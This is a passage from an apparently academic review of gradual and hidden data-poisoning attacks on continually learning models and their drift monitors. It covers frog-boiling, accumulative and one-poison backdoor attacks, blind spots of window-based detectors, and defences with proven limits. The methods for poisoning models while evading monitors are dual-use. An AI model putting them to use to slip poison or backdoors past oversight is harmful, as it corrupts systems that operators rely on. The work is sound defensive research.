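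In the first experiment, the attacker supplied all the new data to a detector that stored 250 requests and always discarded the one most similar to the new arrival. Depending on the exploit, the attacker succeeded after replacing between 0% and 35% of the original number of requests. The detector's centre moved about half as fast as the formula i/n predicts, partly because the attacker's requests could only approximate the ideal poisoned examples.

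They then calculated the share of traffic that an attacker would have to send for each type of exploit if honest requests kept arriving. With 1,000 training requests, the required displacements ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. Setting each one equal to ν/(1 − ν) gives critical shares of 5.5% to 15.2%. For the hardest exploit, the attacker would have to send 179,000 requests a day to a site that receives a million honest ones. That much traffic could be expensive to generate, but attacking a small site would take far less.

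Unlimited memory would not have helped much at these distances. With 1,000 stored requests and a displacement of 0.179, an attacker who supplies all the new data needs 196 poisoned requests if every request is kept, compared with 179 otherwise.

Finally, they simulated an attack with the exploit that had the highest critical share. The predicted minimum was 15.2% of the traffic. The attack failed at 5%, 10% and 14% and succeeded at 16%. This result agrees closely with the prediction, but the test covered only one exploit and one fairly small collection of requests.

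In a related experiment, Kloft and Laskov examined the false positive rate at which the detector should stop learning. The detector initially rejected about 0.1% of honest requests, and they judged 0.5% to be a reasonable limit that would not interrupt learning unnecessarily too often. They measured the rate on 500 honest requests, so 0.5% is only two or three requests, and a production system would need a much larger sample.

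### Honest data that drifts

The proofs assume that honest data keeps its original mean throughout the attack. This is a strong assumption, because a detector that forgets old data is useful mainly when honest data changes.

If the honest mean moves by u radii towards the attacker's target and stays there, honest examples pull the centre towards u instead of 0. The same balance of forces gives

D = u + ν/(1 − ν).

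The total displacement has no limit because u can be any size, although the attacker's own contribution is still limited. For the hardest web exploit, a genuine shift of 0.1 radii in the right direction would lower the critical share from 15.2% to 7.3%. The attacker could wait for such a shift, or choose an exploit that lies in the direction the traffic is already moving.

Drift also makes the attack harder to recognise. If the centre has moved by 0.15 radii, the cause could be an attacker with 13% of the data, honest drift, or some of each. The theorem gives the operator a limit on displacement only if they already know how much of it is honest drift.

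### Three weeks of extra network traffic

In Kloft and Laskov's model the attacker moves a mean, but slow poisoning can also make a detector accept more variation. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this in a detector for Abilene, a research network that connected 12 sites in the United States. The detector measured traffic on 54 links every five minutes and looked for sudden floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim.

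The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the measurements vary most. Normally, a few directions account for most of the variation because traffic on different links rises and falls together over the day. The detector treats the first four directions as normal. It removes the part of each new measurement that lies along them and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

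An attacker who plans to flood one route first sends extra traffic along it at irregular times. The added variation rotates the normal directions towards that route, so a later flood leaves a smaller remainder. If one of the normal directions comes within 10 degrees of the flood's direction, at most 17% of the flood's size is left in the remainder.

The detector retrains every week on the previous week's measurements, leaving out any it flagged. In the gradual attack, the attacker raises the average traffic on the affected links by a fixed percentage each week. Rubinstein and colleagues tried weekly increases of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. They also tested attacks that took place within one training week. The table gives the share of floods the detector missed.

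| Poisoning | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| One week, 10% extra traffic, attacker sees only one link | 28% |
| One week, 10% extra traffic, attacker knows traffic on all links, including future traffic | 38% |
| One week, about 18% extra traffic | 50% |
| Three weeks, traffic rising 5% a week | 50% |
| Three weeks, traffic rising 15% a week | More than 70% |

A preliminary version, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), gave 24% instead of 28% for the attacker who sees only one link, and the same 50% for the three-week attack. It also reported that treating more directions as normal did not protect the detector.

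*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009), a short paper by the same group, reports that the gradual method greatly reduces the volume of extra traffic. The size of the reduction depends on whether traffic is compared with its original level or with the previous week's. If each 5% increase builds on the last, traffic in the third week is about 16% above its original level, close to the 18% that a one-week attack needs. But it rises by no more than 5% from one week to the next, so a monitor that compares consecutive weeks measures a much smaller change.

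Retraining from scratch each week did not remove the poison. Older measurements dropped out of the training data, but the attacker kept adding poisoned ones, and the detector that screened them had been trained on poisoned data. With the three slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic each week. With the 15% schedule, it rejected much more at first, but the rejection rate fell to the same level after about a month.

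The multi-week results come from artificial traffic modelled on one real week. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real measurements, but the traffic changed so much that the detector worked inconsistently from week to week even without an attack. The artificial traffic had the same daily and weekly patterns throughout, which should have made the detector's task easier, so its failure is strong evidence of a weakness. The experiment doesn't show how fast an attacker could poison the detector in real traffic, where legitimate changes might hide the poison or disrupt the attacker's plan.

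### A detector based on medians

ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues developed, changes how the detector measures variation. A few extreme values can dominate a variance, so ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation instead,

MAD = median |rᵢ − median(r)|,

where the rᵢ are the measurements along one direction. For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the median is 0 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the MAD is 1. If the last value becomes 200, the MAD is still 1, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to 90. An attacker has to control half the values before the MAD can become arbitrarily large.

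The detector is built in four steps.

1. Find the centre of the data with a spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements.
2. Search for the direction with the largest MAD. No simple formula gives this direction, so the program tries a grid of angles and refines the best one.
3. Remove the variation along that direction and repeat until there are enough normal directions.
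4. Set the alarm threshold from the median and MAD of the remainders. The program assumes a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large values than a normal distribution does.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares the original detector with ANTIDOTE on real Abilene data. Without poisoning, they performed similarly. When an attacker who could see one link added 10% extra traffic for a week, the original detector's balance of detections and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly.

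Nelson also measured how much the remainder grows for each unit of traffic added to a route. Even with clean training data, the original detector could barely detect floods on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, because the normal directions already lay close to them. ANTIDOTE did not have this weakness, so using medians helped even without poisoning.

A median protects well against a minority of unusual measurements in one training period, but less well against a small change that affects most measurements. If an attacker raises traffic slightly during more than half of the five-minute intervals, the median rises too. ANTIDOTE also retrains each week, so the new median becomes the starting point for the next increase. In the running example, replacing the mean with a median would not stop honest inflation from moving the reference, or stop an attacker with a large enough share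 from imitating that inflation.

### Frog-boiling in network coordinates

In some systems, honest data has no fixed centre to return to. A network coordinate system such as Vivaldi gives every computer a position in an imaginary space, and the distance between two positions predicts how long a message between those computers will take. Each computer adjusts its position after comparing the predicted delays with real ones. An attacker can report a false position or delay responses, so several defences reject reports that differ too much from what was expected.

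*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) shows that small false reports can defeat defences that reject outliers. Each report is close enough to the truth that honest computers accept it and adjust their positions, which makes the next false report look normal. The paper concludes that rejecting outliers cannot secure such a system by itself.

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) does not apply here, because honest computers compare positions only with one another. Suppose two of them are at 0 and 10, and the attacker moves both by 5. They are now at 5 and 15, still 10 apart, so neither detects an error from the other's messages or moves back. Continual learning can have a similar problem when the model's own decisions influence its future data. For example, a recommendation model that has learned to favour certain articles will receive more clicks on those articles, even from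 honest users.

### Classifiers and neural networks

Later work extends gradual poisoning to binary classifiers. *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that separate normal network traffic from attacks and retrain periodically. In its "chronic poisoning", the attacker adds examples that the current classifier labels as normal but that lie close to its decision boundary. Each retraining moves the boundary towards the real attacks, so the attacker can add examples closer to them in the next round.

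The training set in their method only grows, but old data may not slow the attack as it does for a detector that stores a mean, because some classifiers depend mainly on the examples nearest the boundary. Suppose normal examples lie between 0 and 2, attacks start at 10, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the closest examples of each class, at 6. One new example at 5.9, labelled normal, moves the boundary to 7.95, and another at 7.9 moves it to 8.95. The boundary would move just as far if the training set also held a million old examples near 1.

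Practical classifiers usually tolerate a few misplaced examples, so an attacker would need more than a few. Li and colleagues tested support vector machines, naive Bayes and logistic regression on artificial data and three public collections of network traffic, and found that repeated poisoning substantially reduced detection. Their attacker knew the training data but not the type of classifier, and could not change existing labels. The attack relies on the poisoned examples entering the training set labelled as normal, so experts who labelled them correctly could stop it.

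Neural networks are not always easier to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested two gradual poisoning methods against attack detectors for industrial plants. The detectors use autoencoders, networks that compress sensor readings and then try to reconstruct them, and they keep training on new readings. A large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The poisoning methods worked only for a few types and sizes of attack, and neither could hide any of the ten relevant attacks in a widely used dataset from a water treatment testbed.

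This suggests that the simple geometry of a movable centre overstates the risk for some detectors. In a plant, pumps, valves and water levels depend on one another, so false readings have to stay consistent across many sensors to look normal. But the result is weaker than Kloft and Laskov's theorem because it shows only that two particular methods failed. The theorem limits the simple detector's average displacement for every possible choice of poisoned examples, provided that the honest data does not shift and the attacker's share stays below ν.

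## Poisoning that leaves the monitored statistics unchanged

Gradual poisoning moves the monitored statistic slowly, so a fixed reference eventually exposes it. Even a fixed reference may not expose attacks that hardly move the statistic.

### One example in a batch of 1,000

In the running example, if an attacker replaces one of the 1,000 examples with a value ten standard deviations from the mean, the batch mean moves by 10/1,000 = 0.01, about a third of its standard error. With a limit of three standard errors, the chance of an alarm rises only from 0.27% to 0.41%. The variance changes more because it squares the distance. It rises from 1 to about 1.1, or 2.2 standard errors, which would usually still be within the limit.

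If the data had only one feature, a check on single values would easily find this example. In an embedding with 768 independent components, the example may be ten standard deviations out along a combination of components that nobody tracks. It then lies 29.4 from the centre instead of the usual 27.7, and about seven ordinary examples in the same batch lie further out. Gower-Winter and colleagues note that natural changes may also be impossible to detect when a state of the world contributes very few examples.

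*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold et al., 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor with high probability and little effect on ordinary accuracy. The attacker picks a random direction, places one example far out along it and gives it the desired label. Later, adding a multiple of that example to any input makes the model choose that label. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the clean examples, only general facts such as how many there are and how long the longest one is.

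For a linear classifier, the proof requires the poisoned example to have a length r of more than

½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where n is the number of clean examples, R is the greatest length of a clean example, C is the weight that training gives to errors, and τ limits how closely any clean example may align with the chosen direction. If the clean data doesn't vary in that direction at all, τ is 0 and r only has to exceed 1/√C. With 1,000 randomly oriented examples of 768 components, τ has to be about 0.15 for a 95% chance of success, so the poisoned example must be roughly 150 times as long as the longest clean one. That would move the batch mean far enough for most monitors to notice. Much shorter examples worked in experiments on real data, but Peinemann and colleagues deliberately did not test whether an outlier filter would catch them. Their result therefore shows that a tiny share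 of poison can be dangerous, but not that it can pass unseen. (For language models too, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share.)

### Changes that repeat with the window

A much larger change can stay hidden if it averages out within the windows that the monitor compares. In 2025, Hinder and colleagues worked out exactly which changes a two-window detector misses. Suppose the stream mixes two distributions, and f(t) is the share that comes from one of them at time t. Suppose also that each window holds unlimited data, so chance plays no part. The detector then stays silent if and only if every pair of windows W₁ and W₂ that it compares satisfies

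(1/|W₁|) ∫ f(t) dt over W₁ = (1/|W₂|) ∫ f(t) dt over W₂,

where |W| is the length of a window. In words, both windows contain the same mixture on average. The condition doesn't depend on how the detector measures difference, so a better statistic would not help. What stays hidden depends on the reference, as the table shows for a new window of length l.

| Reference | Changes that stay hidden |
|---|---|
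| Sliding, also of length l | Any change that repeats with period l |
| Fixed | Any change that repeats with period l and has the same average as the reference |
| Growing | Only changes within the initial reference period |

Suppose new accounts make up 30% of the payments in one batch and 70% in the next, and the share keeps alternating. Any two consecutive batches average 50%, so a detector that compares two-batch windows finds no difference. Comparing the windows with a fixed reference that averages 50% also misses the alternation. Comparing them with a growing reference reveals it at first, because after three batches the history averages 43% while the next two batches average 50%. After 99 batches, the gap is only 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 examples per batch, chance alone would move a two-batch average by about 1.1 points, so a growing reference can miss the alternation too.

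The swings can even grow until a share reaches 0% or 100%. If the shares are 51%, 48%, 53%, 46%, 55% and 44%, neighbouring two-batch windows still have equal averages wherever the detector places them.

Such a change can affect the model even though it averages out. The toy model moves a fifth of the way towards each batch mean. If the mean alternates between 0.2 for ten batches and −0.2 for the next ten, the model's estimate eventually swings between about −0.16 and 0.16, while every window of 20 batches averages exactly 0.

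Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 examples. The sliding window held 100 examples, and the initial reference held 100 or 150. They applied the permutation test for MMD along each stream, recorded the smallest p-value, and repeated this 500 times. Every stream contained a change, so a perfect detector would give a p-value of 0. The table shows the 10th to 90th percentile range of these smallest p-values for a reference of 100 examples.

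| Stream | Fixed reference | Growing reference | Sliding reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 100 examples | 0.28 to 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Varies for 100 examples, then stays constant | 0.31 to 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Varies for 100 examples, then repeats | 0.26 to 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results matched the theory in all but one of the combinations tested. Lengthening the fixed reference to 150 examples made the repeating stream detectable, because 150 examples do not span a whole number of periods.

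The p-values are unusually high even for an unchanged random stream, where the smallest of many would usually be below 0.27. This is because the constructed streams put the same proportion of each distribution into both windows, which makes the windows more alike than they would be by chance. An operator could in principle treat such close agreement as suspicious.

Combining windows of different lengths lets fewer changes go undetected, because a hidden change then has to satisfy the condition for every pair. If the batch averages repeat every two batches and also every three, they must be constant. Windows of one day and one week work less well together, since a pattern that repeats every day also repeats every week and escapes both. According to Hinder and colleagues, detectors that look for any change within a single window do not have this weakness. But a monitor that only summarises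 each batch ignores the order of the examples inside it, so it misses any change that averages out within a batch.

To exploit these blind spots, an attacker has to know the window length and control enough data to produce the swings. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that most detectors fix the window length, so it may not be hard to learn. But a wrong guess can expose the attack. In the payments example, three-batch windows would average 43% and 57%, a gap of about ten standard errors. Changing the window length at random would therefore make this attack much harder.

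### Making a model sensitive to one later batch

An attacker can also prepare a model to fail while keeping its accuracy nearly normal. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) call this accumulative poisoning in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*. The attacker makes small alterations over many batches. Then a single training step on a later "trigger batch", which can be entirely clean, ruins the model.

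This is possible because the effect of a training step depends on the model's current weights. A step of size β changes the validation loss by about −β g · b, where g is the gradient on validation data and b is the gradient on the next batch. This is the same approximation used in the gradient filter described earlier. These gradients usually point in similar directions, so the loss falls. With β = 0.1, a product g · b of 2 lowers the loss by about 0.2. If the attacker has moved the weights to a point where the product is −20, the same step raises the loss by about 2. The loss can still be low just before that step, because the product depends on the slope of the loss, not its value.

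The attacker therefore looks for weights that make g · b as negative as possible for the trigger batch while keeping the validation loss within a small margin of its original value. Each altered batch trains the model as usual, which keeps accuracy up, but also moves the weights so that g · b falls slightly.

Pang and colleagues trained an image classifier on clean CIFAR-10 pictures for 20,000 steps and then poisoned it for 1,000 more. The poisoning lowered accuracy slightly, from 83.38% to 82.09%, but one further step on a clean trigger batch reduced it to 27.66%. Without the 1,000 steps of poisoning beforehand, a single poisoned batch reduced accuracy only to 72.07%.

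These figures assume a very powerful attacker. The experiment simulated federated learning, where contributors send gradients instead of examples. The attacker could alter the gradients directly and knew the model's weights and random seeds. The trigger batch lowered accuracy by about 12 points at most when the attacker could only make slight changes to the pictures. Altering only 10% of the pictures in each batch lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

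Four anomaly detectors scored the altered pictures as less abnormal than those of an ordinary poisoning attack. Limiting the size of each gradient was a better defense. In the same setting, accuracy fell to 27.66% under a loose limit, but stayed at 69.54% under a limit ten times stricter and at 80.98% under one a hundred times stricter. However, strict limits also slow down learning from clean data.

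An operator with a trusted set could calculate g · b before each step and hold back any batch for which it is strongly negative. Testing every updated model before using it would also catch the collapse. But restoring the weights from just before the trigger batch would leave the model just as sensitive to that batch, so the operator would have to go back to weights saved before the poisoning began.

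In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) try to find the altered pictures by running each new picture through the current model and a much older one, and measuring how far the outputs differ. The attacker designs the alterations for the current model, so they should affect the old one differently. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the defence adjusts the picture to undo the suspected alteration before the model trains on it.

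The older version of the model has to be old enough for poisoned pictures to stand out. In one network, when the old model was four epochs (passes through the training data) behind, the average difference was 0.43 for clean pictures and 0.73 for poisoned ones. At 28 epochs, the figures were 0.73 and 4.02. In another network, poisoned pictures scored lower than clean ones at four epochs and stood out clearly only from 28 epochs on. Pictures of an unfamiliar kind may also score higher than familiar ones, which could be a problem in continual learning. However, Zhu and colleagues found that the scores of poisoned pictures depended more on the age of the old model.

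The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their experiments, starting from 86.3%.

| Defence | After the altered batches | After the trigger batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Limit on gradient size | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Training on adversarially adjusted pictures | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Comparison with an older model | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The new defence did best, but only by about two points over simply limiting the gradients. On a dataset of house-number images, the three defences were within half a point of one another. The attack was also less stealthy here than in the original study. It lowered an undefended model's accuracy by more than ten points before the trigger batch arrived, so a monitor that tracked accuracy might have stopped it.

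Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the comparison and tries to keep the difference small. The more strictly the attacker did so, the less the trigger batch harmed an undefended model. The drop it caused shrank from 30.0 points to 5.4. They tried only one method of hiding, so this trade-off may not hold for others.

### Attacks on a classifier and its drift detector

Some monitors are themselves trained models, and they would add little protection if an attack that fools the main model also fooled them. Yang and colleagues examined whether this happens in the malware system described earlier, where analysts review the 500 most unusual new files. A malicious file evades that system only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector does not rank it among those 500.

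The attacker knows 10% of the original training files and uses them to build substitutes for the operator's models. The attacker then uses the substitutes to compute a single change that can be applied to any malicious file. The change must keep the program working, so in the collection of Windows programs the attacker can alter only 17 of the 2,381 features. In the poisoning version of the attack, the same change is also the trigger hidden in harmless training files.

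Stronger attacks worked better against the classifier alone. In attacks crafted on a substitute classifier, changing features by up to a quarter of their range made the real classifier misclassify 77.7% of malicious Windows files, and changing them by up to three quarters made it misclassify all of them. With the largest changes, 100 poisoned files were enough for a perfect backdoor.

A stronger attack could be less effective than a weaker one against the classifier and the detector together. One of the detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder to group harmless and malicious files around separate centres, and ranks a file as unusual if it lies far from both. Large changes produced combinations of features unlike anything in the training data. The classifier confidently judged these files harmless, but CADE placed them far from the harmless centre and could send them to the analysts.

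Adding more poisoned files could also backfire on the attacker. An autoencoder has to reconstruct every training file, so it must keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another. Yang and colleagues argue that the area around the centre of the harmless files becomes too crowded for this, so the autoencoder moves files with the trigger outwards. In a small autoencoder trained on Windows files, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased the average distance of files with the trigger from the centre from 1.15 to 2.33. In a larger autoencoder under the same attack, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, which is consistent with crowding depending on capacity. But on Android apps the distance rose in the larger autoencoder as well, so size alone doesn't determine whether the files move outwards.

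The other detector, Transcendent, scores a file by its distance from the boundary between the classes. A file far from both class centres can still lie deep on the harmless side, and Transcendent then treats it as typical. Large changes designed to fool the classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. The attacks succeeded far more often when Transcendent used the classifier's internal features instead of a separate autoencoder.

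An attack is therefore likely to carry over when the monitor relies on the same features as the model, and less likely otherwise. This favours a monitor with its own training objective. But the attacker in these experiments optimised each change against only one substitute model at a time. An attacker who targeted a substitute classifier and a substitute detector together might do better.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, altered malicious files to fool a fixed classifier while limiting how much the files changed. They then used the population stability index to measure the shift in the classifier's output probabilities. This is evasion, not poisoning, because the files never enter the training data. As they allowed larger changes to each feature, the share of files that passed as harmless rose from 3.1% to 72.0%, and the average index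 rose from 0.10 to 0.51. Adding a penalty for changing a file's overall pattern of features reduced the index to 0.38 at the largest setting, but it reduced the success rate to 52.7%.

Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. If the classifier's label for 72% of malicious files changes from "malicious" to "harmless", the distribution of its outputs for those files has to change too. But Acharya and Zhang compared a set of altered malicious files with the same files unaltered, a comparison an operator can't make. If the altered files make up 1% of a batch, they can change the share of files in any interval of the output histogram by at most one percentage point, so dilution may still hide the attack.

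## Defences against gradual and hidden poisoning, and their proven limits

When no single batch looks abnormal, the operator has to look for poisoning across many batches or limit the harm it can do. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can usually adapt to it, so a defence's practical value depends on how much it slows the attack.

### Longer comparisons

The simplest addition is a fixed trusted reference beside the sliding one, to show how far the data has moved in total. An attacker can still stop just below the fixed limit, which allows a shift of nearly 0.095 in the running example. Honest drift also forces the operator to renew the reference from time to time. If the operator renews it every quarter from accepted batches, an attacker with a large enough share of the data can shift the data by up to 0.095 each time, or 0.38 in a year. Renewing the reference from independently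 verified data would avoid this, but the sample has to be large, because the mean of 100 verified examples has a standard error of 0.1, which is more than the limit.

Cumulative tests such as CUSUM can detect a small shift that lasts. A year of daily batches in the running example contains 365,000 examples, so the yearly mean has a standard error of 0.0017. A lasting shift of 0.005 would put that mean three standard errors from an exactly known reference. To stay below that, an attacker could replace only two or three examples in every 1,000 with the value 2. But the mean of unpoisoned data often drifts by far more than 0.005 in a year, so in practice this drift limits the test more than sampling error does. An attacker can also push the mean up for a while and then down, so that the evidence cancels out.

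Comparing windows of several lengths exposes gradual poisoning at different speeds, as well as some of the repeating patterns described in the last section. Suppose the mean rises by c per batch and the monitor compares the latest L batches with the L before them. The expected difference is cL and its standard error is √(2/(1,000L)), so their ratio grows with L^1.5. For c = 0.005, the ratio reaches 3 with windows of nine batches. For a rise one tenth as fast, it takes windows of 42 batches. To escape a window ten times as long, an attacker has to slow down by a factor of about 30. However, longer windows raise the alarm late, after the model has trained on most of the poisoned batches, and they raise more alarms for harmless trends.

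### Limiting each contributor

Since the limit on displacement is ν/(1 − ν), an operator can lower it by reducing the attacker's share of the data, ν. One way is to cap each contributor at, say, 1% of every batch. Applying the cap to each batch also stops an attacker from saving up a month's contributions and submitting them in one quiet hour. However, an attacker can get around the cap by opening more accounts, since 25 accounts at 1% each supply a quarter of the data. The cap is therefore only as effective as the checks on who owns the accounts. It also discards honest data from large suppliers.

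Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, prove limits for an attacker who watches the learner after every example and adapts. Each new example has a fixed probability ν of being poisoned, and the attacker may choose any value from a fixed permitted set. Let ℓ(θ) be the attacker's gain when the learner's estimate is θ, and let θ′ be the next estimate. For any function λ, the attacker's long-run average gain is at most the largest possible value of

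ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

because the λ terms cancel from one step to the next. The difficulty is to find a λ that gives a useful limit.

This is easy in the running example. Suppose the learner moves its estimate by a fraction η towards each new example, honest examples average 0, the filter accepts values from −3 to 3, and the attacker wants a high estimate. With λ(θ) = θ/η, everything cancels except ν times the poisoned value, so the average estimate can't exceed 3ν. The attacker can do no better than send 3 every time, so watching the learner doesn't help.

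The result also shows that a fixed filter limits the attacker more than one that follows the learned centre, though the difference is tiny when the attacker controls little of the data. An attacker who controls a quarter of the data can move the mean by up to 0.75 with a fixed filter and 1.00 with one that follows the centre. At 3% of the data, the limits are 0.090 and 0.093.

Bose and colleagues use their limits to choose the strength of a defence, such as a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero. A penalty of 0.25 reduces every estimate to 80% of its value, so it cuts an attacker's push of 0.09 to 0.072 but also reduces the mean of clean data from 1 to 0.8. They have worked out how to choose the strength only for estimating means and for linear classifiers.

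### Waiting, and voting across time

Another defence is to hold all new data for a month before training on it. The operator can then pool the batches, which revealed the sparse poison in an earlier example, and discard contributions from accounts that others have since exposed. An attacker can respond by making the poison sparser or by using backdoor examples that look clean to a reviewer. The delay can also do more harm than the attack, as it would for the advertising model described earlier, which would lose its whole advantage before the month was over.

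Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, assume a limit on when the attacker is active but not on how many examples the attacker poisons. Their defence trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest k models. It assumes nobody can backdate an example, so an attack that lasts five months can affect only five of the models.

Suppose 18 of 24 monthly models classify a headline as politics and six classify it as world news. If an attack reverses five votes, politics still wins by 13 to 11. If each model instead trains on the latest three months, the same attack reaches seven models, and world news can win by 13 to 11.

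The evaluation used 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories from 2012 to 2017. With 24 monthly models, the method provably protected a sizeable share of the headlines that an undefended model classifies correctly. The protection covered attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The undefended model classified only 54% of headlines correctly.

An attacker can respond by poisoning the stream for longer. The method is also hard to combine with continual learning, because the models must not inherit weights from one another. If each month's model starts from the previous month's, a single poisoned month can affect every later vote. Using old models can also reduce accuracy on some topics. When the training data grew from the latest month to the latest twelve, accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, although accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%.

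### Trusted tests and leaking filters

Regular tests on a trusted set measure damage directly, so they can reveal any attack that lowers accuracy on the tested examples. These tests also need a fixed starting point for comparison. If a model is right on 90% of 1,000 trusted examples, the standard error is about one percentage point. A loss of 0.05 points a day is too small to detect from one day to the next, but after 60 days the total loss is three points. An attacker can respond with a backdoor or a targeted error that the trusted set doesn't cover.

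The attacker can also prepare the model so that a single later batch does the damage. Pang and colleagues conclude that the harm then comes "before a monitor can perceive and intervene", which is true of a monitor that tests the model only periodically. Comparing the model's outputs with those of an older version, as Zhu and colleagues do, may expose the preparation. But if the attack began before the oldest saved version was made, both versions contain the poison.

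Filtering every batch has a different weakness, which is that the poison it misses can build up over time. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) studied a model that contributors train together by sending updates. With 3% of contributors malicious, every existing defence they tested slowed the backdoor at first, but its success rate approached 100% over 12,000 rounds, an effect they call backdoor leakage. Even a filter that removed 95% of the malicious updates would let through, over those 12,000 rounds, the equivalent of 18 rounds in which every update was malicious.

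This defence trains two models. The main model trains on updates from all participants and will probably acquire the backdoor. The second model starts from random weights, trains only on filtered updates, and stops training as soon as it has learned the ordinary task. Whenever the main model predicts the class that the attacker is suspected of targeting, the second model makes the final decision. When the data for that class changes, the operator trains a new second model.

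Stopping training early works because sparse backdoors take longer to learn. With 3% malicious contributors, a model reached 99% accuracy on handwritten characters while the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time. With 25%, the model learned the backdoor first, so the method also needs the filter. On this dataset, the two-model system cut the backdoor's success rate by 95% to 99% and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The system depends on a known upper limit on the malicious share in every round, so an attacker who can bring in many accounts while the second model trains could defeat it.

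### Which attacks allow a guarantee

Hu and Duan study when a learner is guaranteed to recover from poisoning in regularisation-based continual learning, where a penalty limits how far each update moves the model. A learner converges if its error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks, T, grows. They describe an attack along three dimensions.

The first is how many tasks the attacker poisons, K. An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed number however long the stream lasts. The second is the strength of each attack. The expected squared size of η, the change to a task's data, may not exceed a budget M. The budget counts as unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and as bounded if it grows more slowly. The third is whether the poison shifts the data on average. Adding 0.1 to every label is a shifted attack, while adding 0.1 or −0.1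 with equal probability is not.

| Poisoned tasks | Strength | Shifts the average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| A constant share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Convergence, with task-to-task verification |
| A constant share | Bounded | No | Convergence, with a suitably chosen penalty |

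The proof of the first row uses a learner that estimates a single number, like the toy model. Let eₜ be its expected error after task t, and let cₜ be the weight it gives to its old estimate. If the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every task, then

eₜ = cₜ eₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ) Δ,

and after T tasks

e_T = Δ + (c₁ c₂ … c_T)(e₀ − Δ).

Every choice of penalty leaves the learner with one of two errors. If the product of the weights does not shrink to zero, the learner never fully corrects its initial error, even on clean data. If it does, the initial error disappears, but the learner ends up wrong by Δ.

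In this example, a stream with a true mean of 5 and a constant shift of 1 has exactly the same distribution as a clean stream with a true mean of 6. No method that uses only the stream can find the true mean in both cases, so the fixed reference and the test set have to come from outside the stream.

In the proof, the attacker poisons every task, although an attack counts as frequent if it poisons any constant share of them. When the attacker poisons only a tenth of the tasks, a learner can compare tasks and reject those with a large shift. But the limit on filters described earlier still applies to batch means. In the running example, an attacker who controls a random tenth of the batches can make two clean streams look identical if their means are about 0.009 apart. Some error therefore remains forever, but it can be very small, so a result that rules out convergence doesn't by itself show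 that the damage is serious.

The second row includes attacks that only add noise. At best, the learner weights each of the T tasks by about 1/T, so noise of variance M leaves an error variance of about M/T. The error variance doesn't shrink if M grows as fast as T.

When M is bounded, the noise averages out, but a careful attacker can delay the averaging by concentrating the noise in directions where the data is least informative. Hu and Duan derive a penalty for each direction that spreads the worst-case sensitivity more evenly. In their test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the attacker could add such noise to every task. The learner improved faster with this penalty than with a standard one.

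### Task-to-task verification

When attacks are infrequent, a task may move the model unusually far because it is poisoned, or because it is clean and corrects the effect of earlier poison. Rejecting every such task could therefore discard clean ones. To avoid this, Hu and Duan combine two consecutive updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out.

1. Train on task t as usual to obtain the weights wₜ, and keep the two previous models, wₜ₋₁ and wₜ₋₂.
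2. Calculate the score dₜ = ‖D₁(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − D₂(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)‖. The matrices D₁ and D₂ depend on the penalties and on the curvature of the loss, and they remove the influence of wₜ₋₂.
3. Compare dₜ with the mean of recent scores. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a chosen multiple of that mean.
4. After an alarm, return to wₜ₋₂. The score can't show whether task t or task t − 1 was poisoned, so the learner discards both updates.

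In the toy model with h = 4, the formulas give D₁ = 5 and D₂ = 4, and the score becomes

dₜ = |5(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − 4(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)| = |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|.

The previous model drops out, leaving only the difference between the last two batch means. This solves the problem of the two causes and, in one dimension, makes the method equivalent to a sliding reference that contains a single batch.

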